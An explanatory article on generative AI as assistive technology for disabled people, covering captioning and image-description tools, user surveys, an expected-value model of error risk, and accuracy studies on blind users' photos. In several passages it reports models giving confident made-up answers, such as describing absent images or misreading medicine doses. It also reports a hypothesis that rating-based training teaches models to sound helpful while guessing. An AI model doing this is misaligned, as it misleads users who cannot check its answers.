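# Generative AI as assistive technology: when imperfect tools beat the alternatives, and the risks of relying on them

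## What are these tools, and what came before them?

Assistive technology is any product that maintains or improves what a disabled person can do, such as a white cane, a hearing aid or a program that reads web pages aloud. *Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026) starts from a similar definition in US law, which covers technology intended to "increase, maintain, or improve the functional capabilities of people with disabilities". Since about 2023 the category has also included generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, speech or images. Disabled people use these models to describe what they cannot see, make impaired speech intelligible, compose speech when they cannot talk, and caption speech they cannot hear.

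How good a tool needs to be depends on what its user would do without it. The alternative may be an older tool, another person's help, or no help at all, and it varies considerably from one use to the next.

A blind person who needs to read a letter can ask a relative to read it aloud, if one is at home. A human visual interpreter, a sighted volunteer or paid worker who describes a scene by phone or video, can read it from anywhere. But a volunteer is a stranger who now sees the letter, and paid interpreting services charge for minutes outside sponsored places such as airports, according to Disability World. A visual description tool, an app or device that uses AI to describe images or read print aloud, can read the letter without involving another person.

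Strangers often cannot understand people with dysarthria, speech impaired by weak or poorly controlled muscles, even when relatives can. People with dysarthria can repeat themselves, bring someone along to interpret, or type. Ordinary speech recognisers have been a poor substitute. In *The AI Quagmire*, a survey by the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB), some respondents with speech disabilities said that voice assistants repeatedly misunderstood them (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026). The newer option is personalised speech recognition, which uses a recogniser further trained on recordings of one speaker.

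Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) covers the devices and methods that supplement or replace speech, including picture boards and tablet apps such as Proloquo2Go, which speaks what its user selects. Someone who cannot use their hands may select letters with their eyes or a single switch, which can be so slow that the conversation moves on before they finish a sentence. Word prediction has reduced this work for decades. Generative models can propose whole sentences, which saves more effort but risks expressing something the user didn't mean.

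Deaf and hard-of-hearing people have had human captioners, who transcribe speech live, at events where somebody books and pays for them. Automatic captions also existed well before generative AI, but the speech recognisers that produced them coped badly with noise, accents and jargon. Much of everyday life had no captions. Apple (2026), announcing automatic subtitles for its devices, noted that subtitles are rarely available for personal videos or for clips that friends and family share.

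### How a photo or a sound becomes text

Most of the recent visual description tools use a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. In a typical design, when a user photographs a tin and asks what is in it, software cuts the photo into small squares, and the model's image encoder turns each square into a list of numbers. These lists represent edges and colours and, in combination, shapes and letters. The model converts them into the format it uses for words and places them alongside the words of the question.

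From there on it works as a text generator. It calculates a probability for every possible next word (strictly, for every word fragment), picks one, adds it to the answer and calculates again. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an introduction to these models, calls this stage decoding. For an image $x$, a question $q$ and an answer made of the words $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the probability of the whole answer is

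$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x,q)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x,q)$$

The photo appears in every factor on the right, along with the question and the words already written. If the label faces away from the camera, the photo favours no particular answer, but the probabilities must add up to one, so the model still produces a word. It could answer "I can't see the label" or "Chopped tomatoes". For a tin on a kitchen worktop, the second may well be more likely, unless the developer has trained the model to admit that it cannot tell.

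Many current speech recognisers work like Whisper, a well-known OpenAI model that anyone can download. Software first charts how much energy the sound has at each pitch from moment to moment. An encoder turns the chart into lists of numbers, and a decoder writes the transcript word by word, choosing each word based on both the sound and the words so far. The decoder is therefore also a language model, as *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out. When the sound gives little or no evidence of what was said, the decoder relies on the patterns of language it has learned.

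*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* reports that three of OpenAI's versions of Whisper produced text for every one of 1,810 clips of silence, music and other sound without speech. Further training can make this less common. One version adapted for Malay produced text for only 9.4% of the 1,168 clips of general noise.

Other researchers report much lower rates. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites one experiment in which Whisper produced text for 40.3% of clips without speech, and another, by Koenecke and colleagues in 2024, that found unsupported content in about 1% of transcriptions. The figures are hard to compare because researchers use different clips and count different things. For someone reading captions of a conversation, the 1% figure is probably the closer guide, since people are talking most of the time. Long pauses raise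 the rate, though, and *Calm-Whisper* (2025) cites evidence that invented text disproportionately affects speakers with impairments such as aphasia (a loss of language after brain damage), whose speech often has long gaps.

Vision-language models fail in a similar way. In an experiment in *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025), a model given an entirely black image justified its answer by describing a person at a sink, "actively engaged in washing dishes". *Mirage Probes* (2026) defines this behaviour, called a mirage, as giving an answer that reads as if it were based on a picture when the model received no image. *MIRAGE* (2026) found no noticeable differences between models' descriptions of absent images and their descriptions of real ones, so the wording gives a reader little help in spotting a mirage.

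A black rectangle is an artificial test, and a well-made app might catch one before it reaches the model. But a photo that misses the label gives the model little more information about the label than a black rectangle would, and a blind photographer may not know that the label is missing.

### Naming and counting the errors

A hallucination is output that the image or sound gives no evidence for, like the dishwasher in the black image. Reading a smudged 3 as an 8 is a more ordinary mistake, because the image gave some evidence for it. In a refusal, the model declines to answer, either because of policy or because it cannot tell. Users may feel differently about the two reasons. One participant in the AFB survey objected to policy refusals by a tool that would not describe photos it classified as adult content.

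An undetected error is a wrong output that the user acts on without realising it is wrong. Whether an error goes undetected depends as much on the user's situation as on the model. If an app gives the wrong use-by date for a carton of milk, a sighted user can check the carton, but a blind user may drink the milk without knowing the date was wrong.

For speech, researchers usually count mistakes by the word error rate (WER):

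$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of words the recogniser substituted, $D$ the number it deleted, $I$ the number it inserted, and $N$ the number of words the speaker said. Suppose a pharmacist says "do not take these pills with milk" and the caption reads "do take these bills with the milk". The recogniser has deleted "not", substituted "bills" for "pills" and inserted "the". That makes three errors in seven words, a rate of 43%.

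The example also shows that the measure counts the lost "not", which reverses the advice, the same as the extra "the", which changes nothing. When nobody is speaking, $N$ is zero and the formula gives no value, so a test set made up only of speech will not capture what a recogniser invents during silence.

### How a screen reader differs

Long before generative AI, blind people were using computers, mostly with screen readers, which are programs that speak the existing text on a screen or send it to a braille display, line by line. A screen reader makes pronunciation mistakes, such as saying "Saint" for "Street" in an address. With the same settings it makes the same mistakes every time, so its user learns to expect them. When a word sounds odd, the user can step through it letter by letter to find out what the author wrote.

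A generated description offers none of this. Models typically choose their words partly at random, so the same photo can yield different answers on different tries. One blind or low-vision job applicant told Silverman and colleagues about asking ChatGPT what the pictures in a hiring test showed, and said the answer "kept changing". The letter-by-letter check also fails, which is easy to miss, because the screen reader spells out the model's answer rather than the text printed on the tin.

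A screen reader can only read text that someone has supplied. It can't tell the user what is in a photo that has no written description, and it doesn't work at all on a paper letter or a washing machine's touch panel. Description tools were developed to handle these cases.

### From Seeing AI to smart glasses

Microsoft released Seeing AI, a free iPhone app, in July 2017. Eadicicco (2017), in *Microsoft's New iPhone App Helps Blind People 'See' What's Around Them*, described it as using the phone's camera to detect and describe nearby people, text and objects. The app had separate functions for different tasks. According to Microsoft's *Seeing AI App is Now Available in the iOS app store*, it read documents and gave spoken hints for getting all four corners into the frame. It also beeped faster as the camera got closer to a barcode, then named the product. It could describe a whole scene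 too, but Microsoft labelled that function "experimental". The company was evidently more confident about print and barcodes than about the open-ended task that generative models were later used for.

Meanwhile, people handled the open-ended tasks. Be My Eyes, a Danish company, launched an app in 2015 that connects blind users to sighted volunteers by live video. The volunteer looks through the user's camera and might read a label or help with a jammed appliance. In early 2023 the company began testing an assistant built on GPT-4, an OpenAI model that could take images as input. OpenAI's *Be My Eyes* quotes the Danish company's technical chief on how this differed from older apps, which could name a ball on the floor but could not discuss whether it was a tripping hazard.

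Be My Eyes opened its assistant, Be My AI, to the public in September 2023, after more than 19,000 blind and low-vision people had tried it (*Announcing 'Be My AI'*, 2023). A user takes a photo, gets a detailed description, and can then ask further questions or call a volunteer to check the result. The announcement warned of hallucinations and told users to keep using their canes and guide dogs.

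Phones' built-in screen readers then gained the same ability. Google added its Gemini model to TalkBack, Android's screen reader, in 2024, and *New AI and accessibility updates across Android, Chrome and more* announced the next year that users could ask follow-up questions. In May 2026 Apple announced more detailed image descriptions for its screen reader, VoiceOver, and a button for asking about whatever is in the camera's view. In practice, this blurs the contrast with older screen readers. The same synthetic voice may now read both the text on a page and text that a model has just written, and the listener has to keep track of which is which.

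By 2026 the tools had also moved from single photos to live video. *September Android Drop* (Kay, 2026) introduced Guided vision, a Google feature that describes what a phone's camera is pointing at and tells the user how to move the phone if the object is out of frame. A user of ScribeMe's Live Assist can ask once and hear a running description, according to Double Tap's *ScribeMe Expands AI Accessibility Tools with Continuous “Live Assist”*. Smart glasses leave the hands free for a cane or a guide dog's harness. Meta's *Our AI Wearables Are “Changing the Game” for Disabled People* (2026) lists AI descriptions on the company's glasses, along with video calls to Be My Eyes volunteers, a chosen friend or relative, and trained interpreters from the company Aira. One model also shows live captions of phone calls inside the lens.

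Be My Eyes still has human volunteers alongside its AI. In March 2026, it counted more than 1 million blind or low-vision users and over 10 million volunteers, up from 6.9 million volunteers in September 2023 (Be My Eyes, 2026). Its chief executive said in Double Tap's *Be My Eyes Surpasses 1 Million Users and Launches Foundation* that about 16,000 new users join each month. These totals don't show how many people use the app in a given week or how many of their questions now go to the AI.

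### Who uses them

The AFB survey gives a better view of everyday use. Between 1 July and 15 October 2025, Silverman and colleagues surveyed 1,735 US adults, 1,070 of whom were disabled. Participants answered online, by phone or in American Sign Language. A working group of 19 disability organisations helped shape the questions.

In Hanuschock and Silverman's analysis, 79% of the blind and low-vision participants used AI visual descriptions, and 51% of those users did so at least once a day. The most common purpose was reading text (93% of blind and low-vision users), followed by describing photos and describing scenes (78% each) and working out details of objects, such as what is in a can (76%). Among deaf and hard-of-hearing participants, 61% used AI captions, and 54% of those users did so daily. Only 27 people in the whole survey used augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), too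 few for reliable percentages.

The 79% can't be generalized to all blind Americans because AFB recruited only people who already used AI at least occasionally. Participants could also volunteer, and Baguhn (2025), in *Expanding the Evidence Base*, invited a conference audience to fill in the survey during its final weeks. Of the full sample, disabled and nondisabled together, 79% were White, 84% had jobs and 72% had at least a bachelor's degree. The survey also defined AI broadly. Its question about visual descriptions covered any AI application that turns pictures into text or reads text aloud, so someone who had only used a print-reading app of the 2017 kind could truthfully answer yes. The daily figure is harder to attribute to these features of the survey. Roughly half of the blind and low-vision people who had taken up these tools relied on them every day, some for tax forms and medicine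 labels.

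## When is an imperfect tool better than the alternative?

Blind people who use generative AI generally know that it makes mistakes. Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday Uncertainty*, interviewed 20 blind screen reader users in the United States and found that many expected wrong answers. One said she "won't hang a life on" an AI description. They used the tools anyway, which makes sense if a tool that is sometimes wrong still leaves them better off than they would be without it, since no perfect tool is available.

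The same app, with the same error rate, can be better than nothing and still worse than an older tool or another person's help.

### Nothing, an older tool or a person

A tool doesn't have to be very good to be better than no help at all. *Research on the influencing mechanism of blind or visually impaired persons' evaluation* (Chen, Pan and Yan, 2025) describes a man in China who casually photographed whatever was in front of him and, when the description mentioned a bench, sat down for a rest. He probably wouldn't have called a volunteer to ask whether anything nearby might interest him, and a wrong description would have meant walking a few unnecessary steps.

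Even when the only alternative is no help at all, an imperfect tool can make things worse. Someone with no way to read a medicine label can leave the bottle closed, so a confident wrong answer is worse than no answer if it persuades them to open it.

It also matters whether the person can put off the decision. Suppose someone has two identical boxes of tablets and will take tablets from one of them tonight, with or without the app. Guessing gives them a 50% chance of picking the right box, so an app that is right 75% of the time is an improvement. If they could wait and phone the pharmacy in the morning, the app should be compared with the pharmacist's advice instead.

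Whether a newer tool is better than an older one depends on how easily users can spot its errors, as well as on its accuracy. When an old print-reading app can't make out a label, it tends to read out gibberish or nothing, so the user knows that it has failed. A vision-language model is more likely to fill the gap with something plausible. The newer tool can therefore be right more often and still be the worse choice for some jobs.

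Then there are people. In the AFB survey, 64% of caption users told Hanuschock and Silverman that human captions were better than automatic ones, and only 14% thought the reverse. But nobody books a captioner for a chat in the kitchen. Blind people often do have someone to ask, and many would rather not. Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026), in *More Than Just Access*, interviewed 19 blind and low-vision Americans who had shifted many small requests from family and friends to AI. For financial, medical and navigation questions they preferred a person, even if it meant asking for help. Chen and colleagues found much the same among 19 people in China, who rated AI lower for reading hospital reports or crossing a street than for ordering food or checking a nail design. (Twelve of the 19 had never used AI before the researchers trained them, so many of these ratings are first impressions.)

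A less reliable AI can still be the better choice because asking a person for help has its own drawbacks. Tang and colleagues' interviewees mentioned volunteers of uneven quality and the effort of starting again with a stranger after spending time on the AI. One woman found that people assumed she couldn't do things, and described everything when she wanted only "the slightest amount of information". Even Roselli (2023), who calls large language models "habitual liars", grants in *No, ‘AI’ Will Not Fix Accessibility* that using an AI in place of Be My Eyes volunteers would give users more privacy and faster answers.

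### A simple model

A little algebra makes these trade-offs easier to see. Let $p$ be the probability that the tool's answer is right, and $B$ the benefit of a right answer. If the answer is wrong, the user notices with probability $d$ and pays a small cost $c$, mostly in time and bother. If the user doesn't notice, they act on the answer and suffer the harm $H$. The expected value of using the tool is

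$$V = pB-(1-p)\,[\,dc+(1-d)H\,]$$

The tool is worth using if $V$ is higher than the value of the alternative, calculated the same way. Doing nothing has a value of zero, if the user really has that option.

Take $p=0.75$, $d=0.5$, $B=1$ and $c=0.2$. Researchers can measure $p$ by testing tools on blind people's own photos, and $d$ by studying which mistakes users catch. The values of $B$, $c$ and $H$ are illustrative. They are in units of what it is worth to learn what this particular label says, and only the user can really set them. With these numbers the formula shrinks to

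$$V = 0.725-0.125H$$

If the user misreads a soup tin and has the wrong lunch, $H$ might be 1, and the tool is worth 0.60, so it is well worth using. If the user misreads a medicine label, $H$ might be 100, and the tool is worth about −11.8, which makes it much worse than doing nothing. It breaks even with doing nothing at $H=5.8$, when an unnoticed mistake does about six times as much harm as a right answer does good.

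A better chance of noticing errors moves that point a long way:

| Chance of noticing an error | Value for soup tin ($H=1$) | Value for medicine label ($H=100$) | Break-even $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | −11.8 | 5.8 |
| 90% | 0.68 | −1.8 | 28 |
| 99% | 0.70 | 0.45 | 280 |

For soup, it hardly matters whether the user notices errors. For medicine, if accuracy stays at 75%, the user would have to catch about 97% of errors for the tool to be better than leaving the bottle shut. If the user catches only 50% of errors, accuracy would have to reach about 98%. When $H$ is large, nearly all the harm comes from the product $(1-p)(1-d)H$, so halving the share of errors that users miss helps about as much as halving the number of errors.

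The same formula applies to the older print reader. If it gets only 60% of labels right, but its mistakes are so obvious that the user catches 95% of them, its value for soup is 0.50, a little less than the AI's. For medicine its value is about −1.5, which is still worse than doing nothing but far better than the AI's −11.8. The print reader overtakes the AI once $H$ passes about 1.9, a level at which a mistake is still not very dangerous.

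Suppose a neighbour reads labels correctly 99% of the time, and the user catches half of the neighbour's mistakes. Before subtracting the burden of asking, the neighbour's help is worth 0.98 for soup and 0.49 for medicine. The AI is the better choice for soup if the burden of asking is more than about 0.38, a bit over a third of the value of knowing what is in the tin. For medicine, the burden would have to be more than 12. Dey and colleagues' participants described roughly this division of labour.

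### Where the model misleads

An acceptable average can hide a very bad result. If someone uses the app to read 99 soup tins and one medicine label, the average value per reading is about 0.48, even though the medicine reading is worth −11.8. The user can avoid that loss by having someone else read the label, as long as they know which reading is the risky one. Dey and colleagues point out that they may not. An envelope could hold an advert or a final demand for payment, and the user has to read it to find out.

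Expected value also treats a tiny chance of catastrophe as equivalent to a modest certain loss. Many people don't, and they aren't obviously wrong. One can always increase $H$, but no particular value for a fatal overdose is very convincing.

$d$ can also vary from one question to the next for the same user. One person in the AFB survey asked an AI tool for the directions on a tube of topical medication and was told to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The user caught the mistake because the medication was an ointment, but could easily have missed the same mistake on a bottle of tablets. Dey and colleagues found that people checked an answer most easily when they already knew something about the subject. If so, $d$ is probably lowest when the user has nothing else to go on. This weakens the case for AI when the alternative is nothing, which is where that case otherwise looks strongest.

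In other ways the model undervalues the tools, because it assigns no value to a wrong answer, and what counts as wrong depends on what the answer is for. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees estimated that half of the links Gemini gave him were wrong or dead, but he got good keywords from it and searched for them on Google. Another used AI to pick photos to share, and didn't mind if it mistook a palm for some other tree, since he only needed to know whether the picture showed scenery or people.

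These values also vary between people. Misreading a soup tin has $H=1$ for most people, but for someone with a severe food allergy the harm is closer to that of misreading the medicine label. Asking a neighbour is easy for someone who likes their neighbour, but some people have no neighbour to ask. *Cripping AI* (2026) draws attention to the often hidden work that disabled people do to get access. With a description tool, that could mean retaking the photo, rewording the question and trying a second app. The user does much of this work even when the final answer is right, so $B$ should be lower than it looks, and much lower for someone with little energy to spare.

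Human helpers make mistakes too. Tang and colleagues heard complaints about sighted people who describe things in no particular order, or who try to be so precise that they call a room "oval-like square". Another interviewee recalled an online post about a photo that an AI tool had described as showing someone's hands on a braille book. A trained interpreter from Aira agreed with the tool, but members of the poster's group thought the book looked more like a sheet of candy buttons.

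Dey and colleagues argue that human errors are nevertheless easier to catch, because a relative can express doubt or take a second look, while an AI tool may give a wrong answer as confidently as a right one. In the model's terms, people would have a higher $d$. This is plausible, but it comes from interviews. Testing it would require measuring how often blind people catch human and AI errors.

Some things users value have little to do with accuracy. Privacy is the clearest example, and it can favor either AI or a human reader. In the AFB survey, 60% of description users preferred AI to a human reader for sensitive text if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. If the tool shared them with a tech company, the figure fell to 17% among disabled users and 28% among nondisabled users. These answers suggest that disabled users are less willing than nondisabled users to trade privacy for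 access, although AFB's researchers note that people often assume disabled users will make that trade.

Independence is harder to quantify. A woman in Tang and colleagues' study was at dinner with colleagues and friends who were discussing the faces in a painting. She read Be My AI's description to the table and asked what they thought, "and then I could be in the conversation". Her companions could have described the painting to her, and might well have done so more accurately, but she would have had to interrupt them to ask.

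### Dignity of risk

In practice, a developer, doctor or relative, rather than the user, may decide how bad a mistake would be and conclude that the tool is too dangerous for a disabled person to use.

The best-known argument against this is Perske's (1972) *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded*, whose title uses the ordinary term of the time for people with intellectual disabilities. Perske ran an advocacy association in Omaha and had toured Denmark and Sweden, where some staff had begun to put risk back into people's lives. In Stockholm, youth clubs took their members to an unfamiliar part of the city and expected them to get home alone by asking strangers and finding the right bus. At a workshop in Örebro, 15 deaf young men with intellectual disabilities ran heavy lathes. They couldn't hear when a machine was about to break, so the foreman taught them to watch for it. Perske concluded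 that "there can be a dehumanizing indignity in safety". He argued that people who are never allowed to fail don't develop, and that others come to think less of them.

He asked for a "fair and prudent share" of risk, judged against the risk that other people already ran in the same factories and houses. For a blind person with a medicine label, a fair comparison might be a sighted person who reads the dose without their glasses. Sighted people sometimes get doses wrong too, and they don't need permission to read the label.

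The idea has since spread well beyond Perske's subject. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026) applies it to generative AI for older people with cognitive impairment, and warns that protective features can restrict what users can do even as they reduce harm. *Risk as a Right*, written for people who provide disability services, weighs the idea against their duty of care, which still applies when a client wants to take a risk.

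I think how far the argument extends depends crucially on whether the user can see the risk. The lathe workers could see the lathe, and the foreman could tell them what to look for. Someone who hears a wrong dose read out in a calm synthetic voice has no sign that it is wrong. Users can choose to take the risk, in Perske's sense, if they know roughly how often the tool is wrong and about what, but not if they believe it is always right. Dignity of risk is therefore a strong argument against keeping a tool from informed adults, but a developer who hasn't measured the error rate or doesn't publish it can't use that argument. It also covers only the user's own risks. A blind parent who measures out a child's medicine is taking a risk on the child's behalf, as a sighted parent would be.

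### "Better than nothing" and its critics

Critics of imperfect tools mostly accept that these tools can leave users better off than they would be with nothing. They object to how companies and designers use that comparison.

Many platforms now automatically generate alt text, the written description that a screen reader speaks when it reaches an image on a web page. In the American Foundation for the Blind's *Beyond Alt Text* (2025), Alex Katsarakes concedes that a vague description is better than none, but calls "better than nothing" a "dangerously low bar". Katsarakes worries about "automated inclusion", in which a company treats machine-written text as enough for accessibility, stops asking people to write descriptions and gives blind readers no way to report a bad one. In *“AI is inevitable” is bullshit*, an accessibility practitioner reports that some shops' AI described the same garment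 differently in different photos.

A blind customer who finds no description of a shirt in a shop's listing may reasonably point an AI tool at the photo, since the customer would otherwise have nothing. "Better than nothing" is a bad excuse for the shop, which knows what it is selling and could write a sentence about the shirt. Much of the disagreement goes away once it is clear whose alternative is being considered. The comparison gets harder if automatic descriptions lead companies to cut the human ones, because the tool has then made the customer's alternative worse.

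Another complaint is that designers misjudge the tools disabled people already have. Liz Jackson coined the term "disability dongle" in 2019 for inventions that win praise from nondisabled people despite disabled people's valid concerns about them. The main example in CASTAC's *Disability Dongle* (2022), an essay on an anthropology blog, is Lechal, a vibrating shoe for blind pedestrians. The company's website presented the white cane as a problem because it had changed little in more than 100 years. The essay replies that the cane hasn't changed because it works, and is fairly cheap. In the essay's count, which excluded unverified reviews, the shoe averaged 2.5 stars out of 5 on Amazon, and one buyer couldn't get it to navigate at all. Students still kept reinventing the shoe and demonstrating it in blindfolds.

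This fits the three-way comparison fairly well. The inventors thought the alternative was nothing, or something primitive, when it was a good tool. Visual description apps are mostly in a better position, since a cane can't read a letter, and many blind people use the apps every day, which people don't do with a dongle. But the essay also makes a criticism that frequent use doesn't answer. Even designers who consult disabled people have often already decided what the product is for and which questions to ask, so the consultation can only confirm the plan.

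Ashley Shew, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech who has a prosthetic leg and is hard of hearing, makes the broadest objection. Her term "technoableism" means a belief in the power of technology that treats eliminating disability as a good thing to strive for. In *Ask Disabled People What They Want. It's Not Always Technology*, Shew describes a friend, Jill, who used a wheelchair and drove an adapted van. One day somebody parked in the marked space beside the van, so its lift couldn't fold out. The apartment managers told Jill to call the police, the police told her to call the managers, and she missed an event she had promised to help with. Jill already had the technology but needed someone to tow the other car.

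For AI, the objection is that a good description tool can make inaccessibility look like a solved problem. A hospital may keep handing out paper forms because it assumes blind patients can photograph them. That is a real danger, but a patient with a form to fill in today still needs to know what it says. Shew doesn't reject such help. She uses various technologies herself and would like them to be seen, in a phrase she borrows from Jen Lee Reeves, as "tools that are useful sometimes".

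Shew also raises the risk of losing the tool later, which the formula leaves out because it compares the options at a single moment. *Symposium Introduction* recounts the case of an Australian woman with severe epilepsy who received a brain implant that warned her of seizures and let her drive again. When the company ran out of money, she lost the implant despite pleading to keep it, which in Shew's view left her worse off. An app is much easier to replace than a brain implant, and there are many other description tools. But a person who has stopped labelling tins in braille, or has lost touch with the neighbour who used to read the post, can't return to the old alternative right away.

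## How accurately does AI describe a blind person's photos?

The chance that an answer is right, $p$ in the formula above, depends heavily on what the user asks and how well the photo came out. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, usually described blind people's photos without inventing anything, but it correctly answered fewer than half of their questions about printed text.

### Two weeks of everyday photos

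Those results come from a diary study conducted between October and December 2024 and reported in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026). Thirteen blind people and seven with low vision took part for two weeks each. All but two lived in the United States, and all already used Seeing AI or Be My AI. The researchers built their own iPhone app, VisionPal, because outsiders can't collect data through the commercial apps. After the user took a photo, GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) described it in one sentence. The user could then ask questions about the photo and rate the exchange.

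The participants produced 551 entries, and the researchers compared GPT-4o's output with each photo. They found no hallucination in 505 of the first descriptions, or 91.8%. Another 41 contained one hallucination, and only four contained more. In one case, GPT-4o described a charger for watch batteries as a dial for adjusting volume or light.

GPT-4o did much worse on follow-up questions. Participants asked 626, and the researchers judged that the photos contained enough information to answer 549. GPT-4o answered 56.6% of these correctly and gave incomplete answers that contained nothing false to another 6.4%. It gave wrong or partly wrong answers to 22.2%. The remaining questions got no useful reply, mostly because the model refused (10.8%) or the connection to it failed.

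GPT-4o gave a relevant answer to 468 questions, and about one in four of those answers (122) contained something false. This rate excludes refusals and failures because they don't matter to a user who has just heard an answer.

Even that result may overstate GPT-4o's accuracy, since it leaves out the 77 questions that couldn't be answered from the photo. A good tool would have indicated that the photo wasn't enough, but the researchers noticed that when text was unreadable, GPT-4o gave a confident-sounding answer anyway.

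Text caused the most trouble. Participants asked 156 questions about printed words, numbers and graphics, more than about anything else. Of the replies, 34.6% were at least partly false and only 41% were right or partly right. AFB found that reading text is also what blind people most often want from these tools. The mistakes were often small and plausible, such as confusing a 100 mg dose with a 200 mg one, or giving the wrong cooking time for a packaged meal.

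GPT-4o did better on visual features, such as the colour of a shirt (77% of answers correct), than when participants asked it to confirm something (68%) or identify an object (58%). Some of the mistakes mattered. One participant asked whether a piece of cheese had any blue mould. The app said it had none, but a friend standing nearby could see the mould. Another participant got the wrong seat number while boarding a plane.

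These percentages are less precise than they look. One participant contributed five entries and another 62, so a few frequent users heavily influenced the totals. The researchers had also told participants not to base critical decisions on the app alone, which may have changed what people asked.

### Why the questions went worse than the descriptions

When a model describes a photo in one sentence, it can omit any details it can't make out. "A tin of soup on a counter" is accurate even if the model can't read the small print. If the user asks how many grams of sugar a serving contains, the model has to read that line or report that it can't. The user has chosen the detail, and people tend to ask about details that are hard to get any other way.

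This probably explains much of the gap. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues offer two other explanations. One is that models become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. That doesn't fit their data very well, because participants averaged only 1.7 questions per conversation and never asked more than seven. The other is that developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people dislike "I'm not sure", so the models learn to sound helpful when they are guessing. This is plausible, but the diary study wasn't designed to test it.

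An accurate first description is weak evidence that the AI will answer a follow-up question correctly, because describing a photo is the easier task. This is true even if the user has checked the description against what they already know.

### Is this better than the older technology?

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues had run a similar diary study with a Microsoft captioning model that predated the generative tools. There, 101 of 316 descriptions (32%) got the top mark for accuracy. The difference between that 32% and the 92% is not enough to conclude that accuracy nearly tripled.

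The two studies defined the top mark differently, though. The earlier study gave a description 3 out of 3 if it matched how a human would describe the scene, while the later one gave it 3 if it contained no hallucination. A caption that said only "a room with a table" could have got full marks in the later study but not in the earlier one. Participants also rated their trust on different scales, giving the older app 2.43 out of 4 and the newer one 3.76 out of 5, which the researchers convert to about 3.07 out of 4.

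Satisfaction, which both studies measured out of 5, is the fairest comparison, and it rose from 2.76 to 4.13. A rise that large is hard to explain unless the tool improved considerably, although satisfaction isn't a measure of accuracy. Unlike the older app, the newer one could also answer follow-up questions.

### Blurred, badly framed and sideways photos

The diary study used whatever photos people happened to take, so we can't tell from it how much of the trouble was due to the photos. Garg, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, using 1,859 photos of packaged products from VizWiz, a large collection of pictures by blind photographers. Of these, 729 had no visible faults, and the other 1,130 had a fault that at least four out of five sighted raters had noticed.

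The researchers asked four models to identify each product. GPT-4.1 (April 2025) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) are commercial. Anyone can download Meta's Llama 3.2 90B and the Allen Institute for AI's Molmo 72B, both from 2024, and run them privately. A caption counted as correct only if it got the type of product, the brand and the variety right, so "a can of cola" wasn't enough for a can of Diet Coke. The researchers checked all 7,436 captions by hand.

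| Condition of the photo | Photos | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 729 | 98% | 96% | 86% | 87% |
| Any fault | 1,130 | 75% | 71% | 44% | 36% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 84% | 76% | 56% | 51% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89% | 87% | 71% | 36% |
| Several faults | 670 | 69% | 66% | 36% | 28% |

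Blur makes small print unreadable before large letters. A model can often still read the brand on a blurred packet when it can't read the flavour, which may be what the user wanted to know. Sometimes it gets neither right. Given a blurred can of Great Value light red kidney beans, Gemini described Dole sliced strawberries in syrup, including the lettering on the label. GPT-4.1 identified the beans correctly.

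Bad framing cuts off part of a product's name, so the model has to infer the rest. GPT-4.1 and Gemini identified Tide Pods from "Tid" and "DS", but none of the four models recognised a partly visible Sprite Zero.

The failures on rotated photos are more surprising, because rotating a photo doesn't remove any information. The models could usually read large logos sideways but had trouble with smaller text. Molmo did especially badly, identifying only 20 of the 55 products in photos that were rotated but otherwise fine.

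Garg and colleagues also report that blur reduced the odds of a correct caption by 88%, bad framing by 84% and rotation by 80%. These numbers look much worse than the ones in the table because odds aren't the same as probabilities. If the probability of a correct caption is $p$, the odds are $p/(1-p)$. For GPT-4.1 and an upright photo of a product with neither a rounded label nor a large panel of text, their statistical model comes to

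$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=3.60-2.11\,b-1.81\,f+1.15\,bf$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the photo is blurred and 0 if it isn't, and $f$ does the same for bad framing. With no faults, the equation gives an accuracy of 97%. Blur alone lowers the odds by 88%, but it lowers accuracy only to 82%. With both faults, accuracy is 70%. Without the last term, the equation would predict 42%. That term is positive because the two faults together do less damage than their separate effects would suggest. The faults presumably overlap, since a word outside the picture can't also be lost to blur.

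### Curved labels

Rounded labels made almost no difference in this experiment, which is surprising because blind people often complain about tins and bottles. GPT-4.1 identified 98% of products in faultless photos whether or not the label was rounded, and in faulty photos it did slightly better on rounded labels. The other three models dropped to 78% on faultless photos of rounded products that also showed a panel of dense text, but there were only nine such photos, so each model got two wrong.

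This is probably because the models only had to name the product. The name is in large letters on the front of a tin, where one photo can capture it, while the instructions and ingredients run around the side. In a March 2025 survey of 86 blind and low-vision people by Garg and colleagues, one respondent said their tool wouldn't read all the instructions on eye-drop bottles. Another described turning a can repeatedly to piece the information together.

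Older tools had the same problem. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite research by Granquist and colleagues in which Seeing AI and OrCam, a reading device, recognised every word on flat material such as magazines, but only 13% of the words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. A product test like Garg and colleagues' can't show whether newer models read curved surfaces as well as flat ones, because identifying a product is a different task from reading the dose on a bottle.

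### Why tests on clean photos mislead

Developers have usually tested their models on photos that sighted people took and shared online. Anders Søgaard, a professor at the University of Copenhagen, says these tests mostly measure whether a model can recognise objects in well-composed pictures (Hildebrandt, 2026, *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*).

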